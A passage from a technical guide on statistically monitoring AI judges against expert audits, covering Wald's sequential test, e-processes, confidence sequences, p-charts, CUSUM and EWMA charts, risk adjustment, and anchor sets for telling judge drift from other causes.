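| True disagreement rate | Chance of an alarm | Average number of audits |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1% | 49 |
| 15% | 10% | 79 |
| 17.5% | 34% | 102 |
| 21% | 74% | 92 |
| 24% | 90% | 70 |

At 17.5%, the gains and losses cancel out, and the score moves up and down until it reaches a limit by chance. An organization should therefore choose the two rates so that it can accept either verdict for a level that falls between them. If it would regret missing a level at 17%, it can't use 24% as the failing rate. If it considers 15% acceptable, as in the batch tests, it should make 15% the sound rate. With a sound rate of 15% and a failing rate of 24%, the test takes on average about 138 audits for a failing level and 90 for a sound one.

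All these figures are approximate, because the score usually jumps past a limit instead of landing on it. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, point out that Wald's limits therefore guarantee only that the two error rates add up to no more than $\alpha + \beta$, not that each rate stays within its own target. In this example that hardly matters, since the false-alarm rate could be at most 1.1%. Limits of $\ln(1/\alpha) = 4.61$ and $\ln\beta = -2.30$ guarantee both rates and require only an audit or two more.

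A bigger drawback for monitoring is that the test ends once a level passes. The level may start to fail a month later, so the organization has to start a new test, with a new 1% risk of a false alarm. Over 1,000 audits, a sound level would go through about 20 tests, with about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm.

### A bet against the level

An *e-process* avoids this problem because it has no fixed end. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of recent changes in statistical practice, describes the idea as a bet against the hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true.

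Suppose a gambler starts with \$1 and bets on each audit that level 4 disagrees with the experts more than 12% of the time. A disagreement doubles the gambler's money, and an agreement multiplies it by 0.864. If the true rate is 12%, the average multiplier is $0.12 \times 2 + 0.88 \times 0.864 \approx 1$, so the game is fair. If the rate is lower, the gambler loses on average. So unless the rate is above 12%, the money can grow large only by luck.

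Under Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, a gambler who starts with \$1 in a fair or unfavorable game has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching \$100. In general, the chance of ever reaching $1/\alpha$ dollars is at most $\alpha$. If the chance of reaching \$100 were higher than 1%, the gambler could plan to stop there and would have more than \$1 on average, which is impossible in such a game. Because the bound covers the whole future of the stream, the organization can check the results after every audit, take a break, or continue after a near miss, and the risk of a false alarm remains at most 1%.

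For a stream of agreements and disagreements, the gambler's money after $t$ audits is

$$E_t = \left(\frac{q}{p_0}\right)^{D_t}\left(\frac{1-q}{1-p_0}\right)^{t-D_t}$$

where $q$ is the rate on which the gambler bets, here 24%. The logarithm of $E_t$ is exactly Wald's score. An alarm at \$100 is therefore Wald's test with an upper limit of 4.61 and no lower one, an equivalence that *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) states in general form.

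With a true rate of 24%, the e-process takes about 84 audits on average to raise an alarm, and Wald's test takes 70. Wald's test is shorter partly because it stops early with the wrong verdict on one failing level in ten. The e-process eventually detects every failing level if the rate stays at 24%, but it can't be used to declare a level sound. To do that, the organization can run a second bet against the hypothesis that the rate is at least 24%. This bet reaches \$10, enough for a 10% miss rate, after about 50 audits of a sound level. Together, the two bets are equivalent to Wald's test with the slightly more cautious limits.

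Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, measured how much this freedom reduces the chance of detecting a real effect, using simulated trials with yes-or-no outcomes and 20 evenly spaced looks. A conventional method designed for those 20 looks detected the effect 86.1% of the time, and an e-process detected it 72.3% of the time. When they checked the data continuously, the e-process did better. An organization that reviews its audits on fixed dates should probably use planned looks, while one that watches every audit is better off with an e-process. Fischer and Ramdas recover some of the loss by raising the payoffs as far as the guarantee allows, since a gambler who jumps past \$100 has won more than the test requires.

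A gambler who sets $q$ at 24% slowly goes broke if the true rate is 17%, even though 17% is well above the baseline. To avoid this, the gambler can split the first dollar among bets on several rates, such as 15%, 18%, 24% and 36%, and add up the results. The total is still fair, so the \$100 limit still holds. The bet on 24% then starts with only 25 cents, which delays the alarm by at most about 25 audits on average if the true rate is 24%. The gambler may also change $q$ between audits, but must do so before seeing the next result. Ramdas and colleagues warn against ever betting everything on one outcome, because a gambler at zero can't recover however strong the later evidence is.

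### When the guarantee fails

Ville's inequality protects against repeated looks but not against a wrong baseline. If 12% is an estimate from 200 audits, the true rate in the good period could be anywhere from about 8% to 17%. If it is really 15%, the game favors a gambler who bets on 24% at odds set for 12%, and the risk of ever reaching \$100 may be as high as 14%. Setting $p_0$ a few points above the estimated baseline is safer, but real failures then take longer to detect.

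The bet must also be fair given the results of all earlier audits. Audits of the same research report break this condition because their results are correlated. With the correlation of 0.3 used earlier, the chance of a disagreement immediately after another in the same report is 38% instead of 12%, and the average multiplier is 1.3 instead of 1.

A simple repair is to treat each report as one round of the game and multiply the money by the average of the report's multipliers instead of by each in turn. A report with two disagreements and three agreements multiplies the money by $(2 \times 2 + 3 \times 0.864)/5 = 1.32$. Ramdas and colleagues note that such averages remain valid no matter how the separate results depend on one another. The money grows more slowly, because five audits of one report count as a single bet.

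### Confidence sequences

A *confidence sequence* estimates how high the disagreement rate is, which an alarm doesn't do. It gives a range for the rate after every audit, and with 95% probability all of these ranges contain the true rate. The 95% guarantee of an ordinary confidence interval applies to only one sample size. If someone recalculates the interval after each audit, the chance that it misses the true rate at least once is much higher than 5%.

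To construct a confidence sequence, one bets separately against every possible rate and keeps the rates against which the gambler has not yet reached \$20. For level 4's 42 disagreements in 200 audits, an ordinary interval runs from 16% to 27%, while a confidence sequence that spreads its bets evenly over all rates from 0 to 100% runs from 12.5% to 32%. The batch test narrowly put level 4 above the 15% limit, but someone who had been free to stop at any time could not conclude that from the same audits.

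The organization can raise an alarm when the whole range lies above the limit and declare the level sound when the whole range lies below it. Sokolova and Sokolov recommend the same approach for ending a trial of a treatment that is unlikely to help, because a committee can interpret a range of plausible effects more easily than a gambler's winnings.

### Failure that begins partway through

So far, we have assumed that the level is either sound or failing from the first audit. But a level may work well for months and then fail, perhaps because someone has updated the assistant. A single bet reacts very slowly to a failure that follows a long good period. After 200 audits at 12%, the gambler typically has about \$0.0001 left. If the rate then doubles, the money has to grow back to \$1 before it can climb to \$100. The detection delay (the number of audits between the start of the failure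 and the alarm) rises from 84 to about 251.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new \$1 bet at every audit and adding up the money in all of them. The bets from the good period are nearly worthless, but a fresh one is always in place when the failure begins. Nobody has to keep track of hundreds of bets, because the total follows from its previous value:

$$M_t = L_t\,(M_{t-1} + 1)$$

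Here $M_0 = 0$, and $L_t$ is 2 for a disagreement and 0.864 for an agreement. For example, two agreements followed by a disagreement bring the total to 0.86, then 1.61, then 5.22. Keeping only the largest bet instead of the sum gives a CUSUM chart, a standard tool in industrial quality control.

The new dollars come from outside the game, so the total grows even at a sound level and will eventually cross any limit. The guarantee is therefore weaker than Ville's. With a limit of $1/\alpha$, the average time to a false alarm is at least $1/\alpha$ audits. A limit of 100 could mean a false alarm about every 100 audits, which is too many, so 1,000 is more sensible.

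Shin and colleagues also describe a version that keeps the risk of ever raising a false alarm below $\alpha$. All the bets must then share a single dollar, so the later ones start with less and less. Suppose the organization starts a new bet every 50 audits and gives the $k$-th bet $1/k(k+1)$ dollars, which adds up to \$1. The approximate detection delays for a jump from 12% to 24% are:

| Good audits before the failure | One bet | New bet every 50 audits, sharing \$1 | New \$1 bet at every audit, limit 1,000 |
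|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 96 | 126 |
| 200 | 251 | 146 | 126 |
| 1,000 | 918 | 196 | 126 |

The last two columns count only the bet that starts with the failure, and the other bets make the alarm come sooner. For an evaluator that runs for years, a delay that doesn't grow is probably worth an occasional false alarm. An organization that would shut down the evaluator at the first alarm may prefer the version that shares \$1.

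The method can use numerical scores as well as yes-or-no verdicts. Shin and colleagues tried it on the point differences in the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball games, assuming only that no game would be won or lost by more than 80 points. The detector found an improvement during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned. Experts who grade each judgment from 0 to 10 could use the same approach.

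### Sharing the false-alarm allowance

With five levels and a total risk of 5%, the Bonferroni correction gives each level a risk of 1% and a limit of \$100. If the organization has reason to suspect level 4, it can divide the total risk unequally, as long as it does so in advance. If it assigns 2% to level 4 and 0.75% to each of the others, level 4's limit falls to \$50 and each of the other limits rises to \$133.

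Holm's method also works, because $1$ divided by the most money a gambler has had so far is a p-value that is valid at any time. Once one level has reached \$100, the limit for the next drops to \$80, then \$60, \$40 and \$20. Testing the levels in a fixed order from the top gives each one the full 5% and a limit of \$20, but an alarm at level 4 then counts only after one at level 5.

| Rule | Limit for level 4 | Average audits to reach it at 24% |
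|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | \$100 | 84 |
| Holm's method, after one alarm elsewhere | \$80 | 80 |
| 2% for level 4 | \$50 | 71 |
| Fixed order from the top | \$20 | 55 |

The differences are modest because the money grows exponentially, so halving the limit saves only about 13 audits. Equal shares are a reasonable default. The fixed order saves the most audits, but it can miss a fault at level 4 in same-inputs audits, as it can with the batch tests.

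The organization can also average the five gamblers' money and raise an alarm at \$20. This detects a mild failure at several levels sooner than separate bets do, but it doesn't identify the failing level, so it works better as an early warning.

Showing that every level is sound doesn't require dividing the error risk among the levels. Suppose each of five levels has its own test with a 5% risk of wrongly declaring it sound, and the organization approves the evaluator only if all five pass. If some level is failing, the organization can approve the evaluator only if that level's test is wrong, which happens at most 5% of the time.

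In *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) use this reasoning to audit AI verifiers, models that judge answers after training on debates between other models. They use reworded questions from several generators to check whether this training has made a verifier worse at related questions. The lowest of the generators' bounds holds for all of them at full confidence. They bet their whole stake on the verifier passing each rewording, so a single failure reduces the stake to zero. With an error allowance of 5%, they need 59 successes in a row to show that at least 95% of rewordings are safe. A level with a normal disagreement rate of 12% could almost never pass such a test.

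### Moving audits toward a suspect level

Once level 4 looks suspicious, the organization will want to direct more of its audits there. This introduces no bias as long as experts pick the judgments within each level at random, because level 4's gambler bets only on level 4's audits, and the odds on the next audit don't depend on how many audits there will be.

Picking suspicious judgments within a level is different, because it inflates the raw disagreement rate. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 judgments at level 4 look doubtful, for example because an AI checker objects to them. Experts would disagree with 40% of these and with 8% of the other 800, or 14.4% overall. If they audit half of the doubtful judgments and one in eight of the others, they will typically find 40 disagreements among the 100 doubtful judgments and 8 among the 100 others. The raw rate is then 48 out of 200, or 24%, which makes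 an ordinary level look like a failing one.

*Inverse-probability weighting* removes this bias. Before each audit decision, the organization records the probability $\pi$ that it will select the judgment, then lets a random number decide. Each disagreement counts as $1/\pi$ disagreements. The 40 disagreements among doubtful judgments count double and the 8 others count eightfold, so the estimate is $(80 + 64)/1{,}000 = 14.4\%$, as it should be. The gambler can use the same weights. Each judgment, audited or not, multiplies the money by

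$$1 + \lambda\left(\frac{R\,X}{\pi} - p_0\right)$$

where $R$ is 1 if an expert audits the judgment and 0 otherwise, $X$ is 1 if the expert disagrees, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. On average, $RX/\pi$ equals the true disagreement rate, so the game is still fair at $p_0$. If experts audit everything, $\lambda = 1.14$ gives the earlier multipliers of 2 and 0.864. With fewer audits, $\lambda$ has to be smaller because each disagreement moves the money further.

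Every judgment's chance of being audited, $\pi$, should be well above zero. If $\pi$ is 1%, a single disagreement counts as 100 and can decide the whole result. A judgment with no chance of an audit is worse, because no weighting can correct for leaving it out.

Focusing audits on doubtful judgments can make the estimate less precise. In the example, the standard error is about 2.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 if experts had audited a fifth of both groups. The extra audits of doubtful judgments add less precision than is lost by auditing fewer of the large remainder. The best plan makes the audit probability proportional to the standard deviation of the expert's verdict, which here means auditing 31% of the doubtful judgments and 17% of the others. Even this lowers the standard error only to 2.2 points. Auditing mostly doubtful judgments makes sense for finding and correcting wrong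 verdicts, but it is a poor way to measure a rate.

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, developed a method that learns the best audit probabilities as it goes. Several cheap AI judges label every item. After about 30 human labels from random audits, the method starts to predict how uncertain each new item's human label is and sets the audit probability accordingly, never below a fixed minimum. It also uses the AI labels of unaudited items, adjusting the estimate if the audited items happen to have higher AI scores than the rest. The method produces a confidence sequence, so people can stop auditing as soon as the range is narrow enough.

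They tested the method on 10,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena to estimate how often the AI model DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with human preferences (about 62% of the time). Their method needed about 870 human labels on average to get a range 10 percentage points wide, while the best rival needed about 1,100. It also needed the fewest labels in two other tests, on the political leaning of news articles (483 against 566) and on misinformation in headlines (616 against 742).

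Most of the saving seems to come from better use of the AI labels, not from the choice of items. In simulated data, choosing items adaptively took only about 10% fewer labels than random audits. Choosing items on which the AI judges were unsure did no better than random, and choosing items on which they disagreed with one another did much worse. With random audits throughout, the new way of combining human and AI labels needed 36% fewer labels than a standard one. The confidence sequences also stayed valid when Gao and colleagues gave the AI judges strong biases or shared errors, because validity depends on the random audits, not the judges.

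Even 870 labels is more than twice the roughly 360 needed for a single ordinary interval of the same width, planned in advance and without AI judges. Being free to stop at any time therefore requires many more labels here. Gao and colleagues also assume that the stream doesn't change over time and that human labels contain no errors. A failing level violates the first assumption, and experts who err on 4% to 10% of items violate the second. The method is therefore better suited to measuring a level's baseline during a stable period than to detecting when the level starts to fail.

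## Keeping a control chart for each level

Factories and hospitals usually monitor a stream of results with a *control chart*, which is older and simpler than the betting methods. It plots a measure of quality over time, such as level 4's weekly disagreement rate, and shows limits that the measure should rarely cross if nothing has changed. Walter Shewhart introduced it at AT&T in 1924 (Chang and Ghafariasl, 2025, *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions*).

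Shewhart wanted to separate ordinary variation from changes that have a cause. Experts may disagree with five judgments one week and eight the next even though level 4 works as before. A faulty update to the assistant is an *assignable cause*, which someone can find and remove. An organization that investigates every rise will spend most of its time trying to explain chance variation.

*Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* (Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall, 2024) divides the work into four phases. The organization first decides what to measure and checks that its measurements are good enough. In the setting-up period, it reviews past results, removes those with a known fault, and calculates a baseline and limits from the rest. In the monitoring period, it compares each new result with these limits. It also checks from time to time whether the baseline still fits. Zwetsloot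 and colleagues warn against removing unusual results that are valid. If the organization drops every bad week from the setting-up period, its baseline will be too low.

### A p-chart for level 4

The standard chart for a proportion is the *p-chart*. With a baseline rate $p_0$ and $n$ audits per period, its limits are

$$p_0 \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}}$$

The square root is the standard error of the period's rate. For level 4, with a baseline of 12% and 50 audits a week, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points, so the upper limit is 25.8%. It therefore takes at least 13 disagreements in a week (26%) to raise an alarm. The lower limit would be negative, so level 4 has none.

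For a measure with a bell-shaped distribution, about 0.3% of points from a stable process fall outside three-standard-error limits, half of them above the upper limit. Disagreement counts are skewed, and a sound level 4 reaches 13 disagreements in 0.51% of weeks.

Statisticians describe a chart by its *average run length*, the average number of points until it raises an alarm. This should be long while the level is sound, because any alarm then is false. Here it is 195 weeks, or about 9,800 audits, but the chance of a false alarm in the first 20 weeks is about 10%. Research papers mostly use a run length of 200 or 370 points, but Zwetsloot and colleagues advise choosing it based on the consequences of false and missed alarms instead.

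If level 4's true rate rises to 21%, each week has a 24% chance of an alarm. The average run length is then 4.2 weeks, so detection takes about 210 audits.

The chart works badly with only 10 audits per period. The upper limit rises to 42.8%, so it takes five disagreements to raise an alarm. This happens by chance about once every 2,700 audits, more than three times as often as with 50 audits per period. The chart also takes longer to detect a rate of 21%, about 250 audits. Moving the limit doesn't help much, because the number of disagreements must be a whole number. Lowering the threshold from five to four would cause a false alarm about once every 420 audits.

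But a longer period delays alarms, because the chart can't raise one before the period ends. If the organization updates the assistant mid-period, the audits from before the update also dilute those from after it. Starting a new period at each update avoids this.

### Adding up evidence with a CUSUM

A p-chart judges each week alone, so it can miss a moderate rise that lasts for months. The *cumulative sum* chart, or CUSUM, carries evidence forward from one audit to the next. Its score is

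$$X_t = \max(0,\; X_{t-1} + W_t)$$

where $X_0 = 0$ and $W_t$ is the log-likelihood score from Wald's test: $\ln(p_1/p_0)$ for a disagreement and $\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$ for an agreement. Unlike Wald's score, this one can't fall below zero, so a long good period doesn't delay the alarm as it does with a single bet.

To detect a rise from 12% to about 22%, the scores are 0.606 and -0.121. Their ratio is almost exactly five to one, so an auditor can add 5 points for each disagreement and subtract 1 for each agreement. Ten audits might go like this:

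| Audit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert disagrees | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Score | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 15 |

Suppose the CUSUM's alarm threshold is 46, and three successive weeks of 50 audits each have 11, 12 and 11 disagreements. The p-chart does not signal, because no week reaches 13. The CUSUM rises by at least 16, 22 and 16 points, so it passes 46 by the end of the third week.

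The organization can set the threshold by simulation. A computer generates audits, each with a 12% chance of disagreement, runs the chart until the first alarm, and records how many audits that took. It repeats this thousands of times and averages the counts. If the average is too low, the organization raises the threshold and repeats the simulation. The standard deviation of the counts is about as large as their average, so even 1,000 repetitions leave a standard error of about 3% in the average.

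With whole-number scores, an exact calculation is also possible. If $A_x$ is the average number of audits until an alarm from a score of $x$, and the chance of disagreement is $p$, then

$$A_x = 1 + p\,A_{x+5} + (1-p)\,A_{x-1}$$

Here $A_x$ is 0 from the threshold upward, and a score of zero stays at zero after an agreement. With a threshold of 46, there are 46 such equations, one for each score from 0 to 45. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, used the same idea for scores that are not whole numbers by multiplying them by 60 and rounding, which gave about 270 possible values.

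A threshold of 46 gives the CUSUM slightly fewer false alarms than the weekly p-chart. The table shows the average number of audits until an alarm:

| True disagreement rate | p-chart, 10 audits per period | p-chart, 50 audits per period | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% (sound) | 2,700 | 9,800 | 10,100 |
| 15% | 1,010 | 1,660 | 1,020 |
| 21% | 250 | 210 | 145 |
| 24% | 149 | 118 | 95 |
| 36% | 37 | 53 | 39 |

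The CUSUM detects a rise to 21% about 65 audits sooner than the weekly p-chart. These figures assume the CUSUM's score is zero when the failure begins, but it will often be higher. Steiner and colleagues cite a 1986 proof by Moustakides that log-likelihood scores give the shortest run length at the failing rate they are designed for, among charts with the same run length at the sound rate.

The CUSUM also compares well with the betting method that starts a new bet at every audit. At a true rate of 24%, that method took up to 126 audits to raise an alarm, even though its limit guaranteed an average of only 1,000 audits between false alarms. That guarantee is conservative, whereas the CUSUM's threshold is exact if audits are independent and the baseline is known. If either assumption fails, the calculated run length is wrong.

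*KAISEN* (2026), a system for auditing clinical risk models, illustrates the trade-off on less tidy data. It tested three CUSUM thresholds in 48 runs with a planted change. Doubling the threshold from the lowest to the highest cut false alarms from 59 to 11, while detected changes fell only from 41 to 38. The average delay for detected changes rose from 1.5 to 2.9 monitoring windows.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) compares a CUSUM with a plain threshold for detecting when a language model starts to make things up. With the same scores, the CUSUM shortened the detection delay by 4.5 tokens (95% interval 1.8 to 7.1). The paper estimates the run length before a false alarm by joining all the error-free texts into one stream and dividing its length by the number of alarms. An organization could do the same with audits from a good period, but it would need tens of thousands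 of audits to check a run length of 10,000.

### A moving average that forgets

The *exponentially weighted moving average*, or EWMA, gives each period's rate $x_t$ a weight that shrinks as it gets older:

$$Z_t = \lambda x_t + (1-\lambda)Z_{t-1}, \qquad Z_0 = p_0$$

With $\lambda = 0.2$, the latest week counts for 20%, the week before for 16%, and the one before that for 12.8%. If $\sigma$ is the standard error of a single week's rate, the limits are

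$$p_0 \pm L\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{2-\lambda}\left[1-(1-\lambda)^{2t}\right]}$$

With $L = 3$, level 4's upper limit is 14.8% in the first week and 15.5% in the second, and it levels off at 16.6%. In the example with 11, 12 and 11 disagreements, the average rises to 14.0%, then 16.0%, then 17.2%, so the chart raises an alarm in the second week. If the organization used the final limit from the start, the alarm would come a week later. Course notes from Montana State University recommend the exact early limits for this reason.

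Zwetsloot and colleagues call the EWMA easier to understand but less well founded than the CUSUM. Both detect small lasting changes sooner than a p-chart, while a p-chart is better at catching a single very bad week. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend running a p-chart or similar chart alongside an EWMA or CUSUM. The organization has to calculate the false-alarm rate for both charts together.

An EWMA's limits also usually come from simulation. *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) describes a version that averages p-values instead of the rates, which controls the average run length without simulation. An organization that cares only about rises can use a one-sided EWMA, so improvements never raise an alarm. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) uses one to monitor predictive models with few labeled results.

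### When the limits are wrong

An uncertain baseline is the biggest problem, as it can be with the betting methods. If the baseline is set at 12% but the true rate is 15%, the p-chart will raise a false alarm about every 33 weeks instead of every 195, and the CUSUM about every 1,000 audits instead of every 10,000. Chang and Ghafariasl mention a guideline of 100 to 125 observations for setting up a chart. That is far too few for yes-or-no audits, because an estimate of 12% from 125 audits could mean a true rate anywhere from 6% to 18%. Even with 1,000 audits, the range is 10% to 14%. Zwetsloot and colleagues concede that a chart generally needs an impractically long setup period to perform as though the baseline were known.

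*Self-starting* charts begin after a few audits and update the baseline as they go. But if a level gets worse slowly, the baseline will rise with it and the chart may never raise an alarm. Occasionally comparing new results with the original baseline audits guards against this.

The p-chart's formula also assumes that weeks differ only by chance. If each week's 50 audits are made up of five from each of ten research reports, with the correlation of 0.3 used earlier, the standard error rises from 4.6 to 6.8 points, and a sound level reaches 13 disagreements about once in 25 weeks. Differences between auditors can add variation too. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a study of how often medical readers accept an AI's output, gives each reader a separate baseline rate of agreement. At level 4, a week in which the strictest expert does most of the audits could look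 like a failure.

One repair is to calculate the limits from the scatter of weekly rates in the setting-up period. Zwetsloot and colleagues say that this works if the scatter includes no assignable causes. With a standard error of 6.8 percentage points, the limit becomes 32.5%, or 17 disagreements. Detecting a rise to 21% then takes about 11 weeks instead of four. It is better to spread the audits over more reports, and each expert's work over all weeks, because this removes much of the variation.

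When disagreements are rare, weekly rates provide little information. With a baseline of 1% and 50 audits a week, most weeks have no disagreements. An alarm limit of three would be reached by chance about once in 72 weeks, while a limit of two would cause a false alarm about every 11 weeks. A CUSUM avoids the need to choose a weekly limit because it updates after each audit, but it still needs several disagreements before it can detect a change.

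Many users add *run rules*, which raise an alarm when points inside the limits form a suspicious pattern. The rules Western Electric published in the 1950s include alarms for two out of three points beyond two standard errors and for eight in a row on the same side of the baseline. For level 4, the two-out-of-three rule means 11 or more disagreements in two of three weeks. Adding it shortens the time between false alarms from 195 weeks to about 153, and each further rule adds more false alarms. With the two-out-of-three rule, detecting a rise to 21% takes 163 audits instead of 210, but the CUSUM needs only 145 and has fewer false alarms.

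Charting five levels has the same effect. Together, five independent p-charts produce a false alarm about every 39 weeks. To restore the original interval with CUSUMs, the organization can raise each threshold from 46 to 59. Detecting a rise to 21% then takes about 195 audits at a level instead of 145.

### Monitoring AI judges in practice

No peer-reviewed study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used a control chart to track how often experts disagree with an AI judge. Control charts are more common on other AI systems. For example, *CURA* (2026) uses a CUSUM to warn when an AI agent operating a computer is about to fail, and sets the threshold from successful runs. With a 10% false-alarm allowance, it detected 42% of failures, half of them at least 31 steps before the run ended.

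The closest case in routine use is at Meta. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes AI judges that assess customer-service conversations, and audits that check both these judges and the human reviewers. The audits measure the share of real problems a judge flags minus the share of sound cases it flags. When this score drops, Meta investigates the humans as well as the AI. The first audit gave -0.02 for one kind of problem, no better than guessing, although the judges had been in use for over a year and each component had looked acceptable. The final audit gave 0.55.

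Luo and Gao plot this measure daily, using the preceding 14 days of data, but report no control limits or run lengths. Neighboring points share 13 days of data, so a run of low points may reflect a single bad day. Their 138 daily readings cover only about 11 non-overlapping 14-day periods. A moving average without proper limits is a poor alarm. The moving average in *Who Drifted* raised false alarms in unchanged streams, and 16 of its 60 detections came before the real change.

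The same gap, measured for the auditors, determines how much of a real change a chart can show. If auditors reject 10% of correct verdicts and accept 10% of wrong ones, a rise of about 11 points in wrong verdicts at level 4 raises disagreement by only 9 points.

After several months, Meta's human reviewers no longer disagreed with any of the audit's reference labels. Luo and Gao take this to mean that the measurement had stopped working, not that the reviewing was perfect. An organization should investigate disagreement that is unusually low as well as unusually high. Level 4's p-chart has no lower limit, so the organization could add an alarm for any week without disagreements, which chance alone would produce about once in 600 weeks.

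### Adjusting for the difficulty of each task

A harder mix of tasks raises disagreement even if the judges work as well as before. Steiner and colleagues solved this problem for heart surgery with a *risk-adjusted* CUSUM, which compares each result with the rate expected for that patient. They had records of 6,994 operations at a British center from 1992 to 1998. They used the first two years to estimate how the risk of death within 30 days depended on a standard score based on age, kidney function and other factors. The estimated risk ranged from 2.5% to 86%.

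In their method, $p_t$ is the expected rate for case $t$, and the chart looks for a doubling of the odds, $p_t/(1-p_t)$. The score is

$$W_t = \ln\frac{2}{1+p_t}\ \text{for a bad result},\qquad W_t = -\ln(1+p_t)\ \text{for a good one}$$

With the disagreement rates used earlier, 5% on easy findings and 25% on hard ones, a disagreement at level 4 adds 0.64 for an easy finding and 0.47 for a hard one. An agreement subtracts 0.05 for an easy finding and 0.22 for a hard one. If hard findings become much more common, an ordinary chart will soon raise an alarm, while the adjusted chart will continue as before.

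Without the adjustment, trainee surgeons looked unusually good in Steiner and colleagues' charts, and one experienced surgeon looked unusually bad. The trainees had lost 2.5% of their patients, against 6.6% overall. Both alarms disappeared after the adjustment, because the experienced surgeon had been given harder cases. Also, when a trainee's operation ran into serious trouble, a senior surgeon took over and the result counted as the senior's. An evaluator that passes difficult judgments from junior to senior judges would distort its charts in the same way.

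The scoring method also affects how quickly a chart detects a change. Steiner and colleagues set their chart's threshold so that false alarms would be 9,600 patients apart on average, or about nine years at that center. The chart took an average of 215 patients to detect a doubling of the odds of death. A simpler chart that added up observed minus expected deaths took 485 with the same false-alarm rate.

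Risk adjustment can only correct for difficulty that somebody has measured. The surgical score left out some factors, such as technically difficult arteries, partly because surgeons would have to judge them and could exaggerate the risk to make their results look better. For the same reason, the judges at level 4 should not rate the difficulty of their own tasks. The assistant should not rate difficulty either, because an update that makes it worse at judging may also make it rate more tasks as hard, which would hide the failure.

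### Judging each level by what it received

A chart of level 4's from-source audits includes inherited errors. Suppose level 4's own error rate is 5%, and a faulty critique from level 3 makes level 4 wrong in 80% of the cases it would otherwise have judged correctly. If the share of faulty critiques doubles from 10% to 20%, level 4's total error rate rises from 12.6% to 20.2%. An ordinary chart would signal a problem at level 4 even though level 4's own error rate is still 5%.

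*Cause-selecting charts* deal with this by predicting a stage's result from its input and charting only the difference between the actual and predicted results. They come from manufacturing, where a part may fail inspection at one machine because the previous machine cut it badly. Steiner and colleagues' formula can do the same for level 4 if the soundness of the critiques replaces the patient's risk. The expected error rate is 5% with sound critiques and 81% with faulty ones, so a wrong verdict adds 0.64 to the score when the critiques are sound but only 0.10 when they are faulty. Doubling the share of faulty critiques then no longer causes alarms at level 4, though it should cause one at level 3, which produced them.

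This requires an expert who knows the source to judge whether the critiques were sound. If the expert overlooks a faulty critique, the chart attributes an inherited error to level 4. The chart also reacts slowly if the judges become more easily misled by faulty critiques, since only a tenth of their work tests this.

In *Monitoring of process and risk-adjusted medical outcomes using a multi-stage MEWMA chart*, Ayad and Sibanda (2020) combined several stages in a single chart. They modeled births at a hospital in Bristol, England, using four outcomes: a prolonged first stage of labor, a prolonged second stage, a severe tear and heavy bleeding. The model predicted each outcome from the mother's risk factors, procedures such as inducing labor and, for later outcomes, what had happened earlier. The chart tracked a weighted average of how far the results departed from all these predicted relationships.

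Ayad and Sibanda tested the chart on simulated patients, with a limit that gave an average of 200 patients between false alarms. When the rate of severe tears doubled, the chart still took an average of about 125 patients to signal, and when the rate quadrupled, it took 60. At the hospital's 6,400 deliveries a year, this limit would give a false alarm about every 11 days. Some of the results also look unreliable. When they strengthened the link between tears and bleeding, the chart took an average of 22 patients to signal one size of change but 97.5 to signal a larger one. They ran 5,000 simulations for each, so the difference can't be due to chance.

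The combined chart also doesn't show which stage is at fault. Ayad and Sibanda intend an alarm to start a detailed investigation of every part of the process. *Multivariate Statistical Process Control Charts and the Problem of Interpretation* (Bersimis, Panaretos and Psarakis, 2009) describes finding the source of an alarm as a general difficulty with charts that combine several measures. The most valued remedy splits the combined statistic into a contribution from each variable, but there is more than one way to split it. Five cause-selecting charts are therefore more useful than one combined chart for an organization that wants to find the failing level, even though the false-alarm allowance has to be divided among them.

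## Tracing an alarm to the evaluator, the auditors or the tasks

An alarm at level 4 means that experts disagree with level 4's judgments more often than before. The judges may have got worse, perhaps because someone updated their assistant. But the experts may have changed their standards, level 3 may be sending up worse critiques, or the findings under review may have become harder to judge. An organization that mistakes the cause could replace a good assistant or keep a bad one.

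AI judges can change abruptly when a new model version replaces the old one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes a switch from one version of the model Mistral Small to the next. The new version gave 93% of the proposals it judged the same score, and 59% of the top-rated group changed. Upgrades also don't reliably improve a judge. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared AI judges with the next larger or newer model in the same family on fixed sets of answers. Only two of the 18 comparisons showed a significant gain after Holm's correction. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can also lose agreement with people because the cases it receives have changed.

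### Anchor sets

*Who Drifted* deals with a simpler version of the problem. A company has an AI judge score its product's answers, and an alarm sounds when the scores fall. Either the product has got worse or the judge has become stricter. To tell which, the company sets aside an *anchor set* before monitoring starts, a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. At regular intervals, the current judge scores a randomly chosen anchor again. Changes in the product can't affect the anchors, so a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones means the judge has changed.

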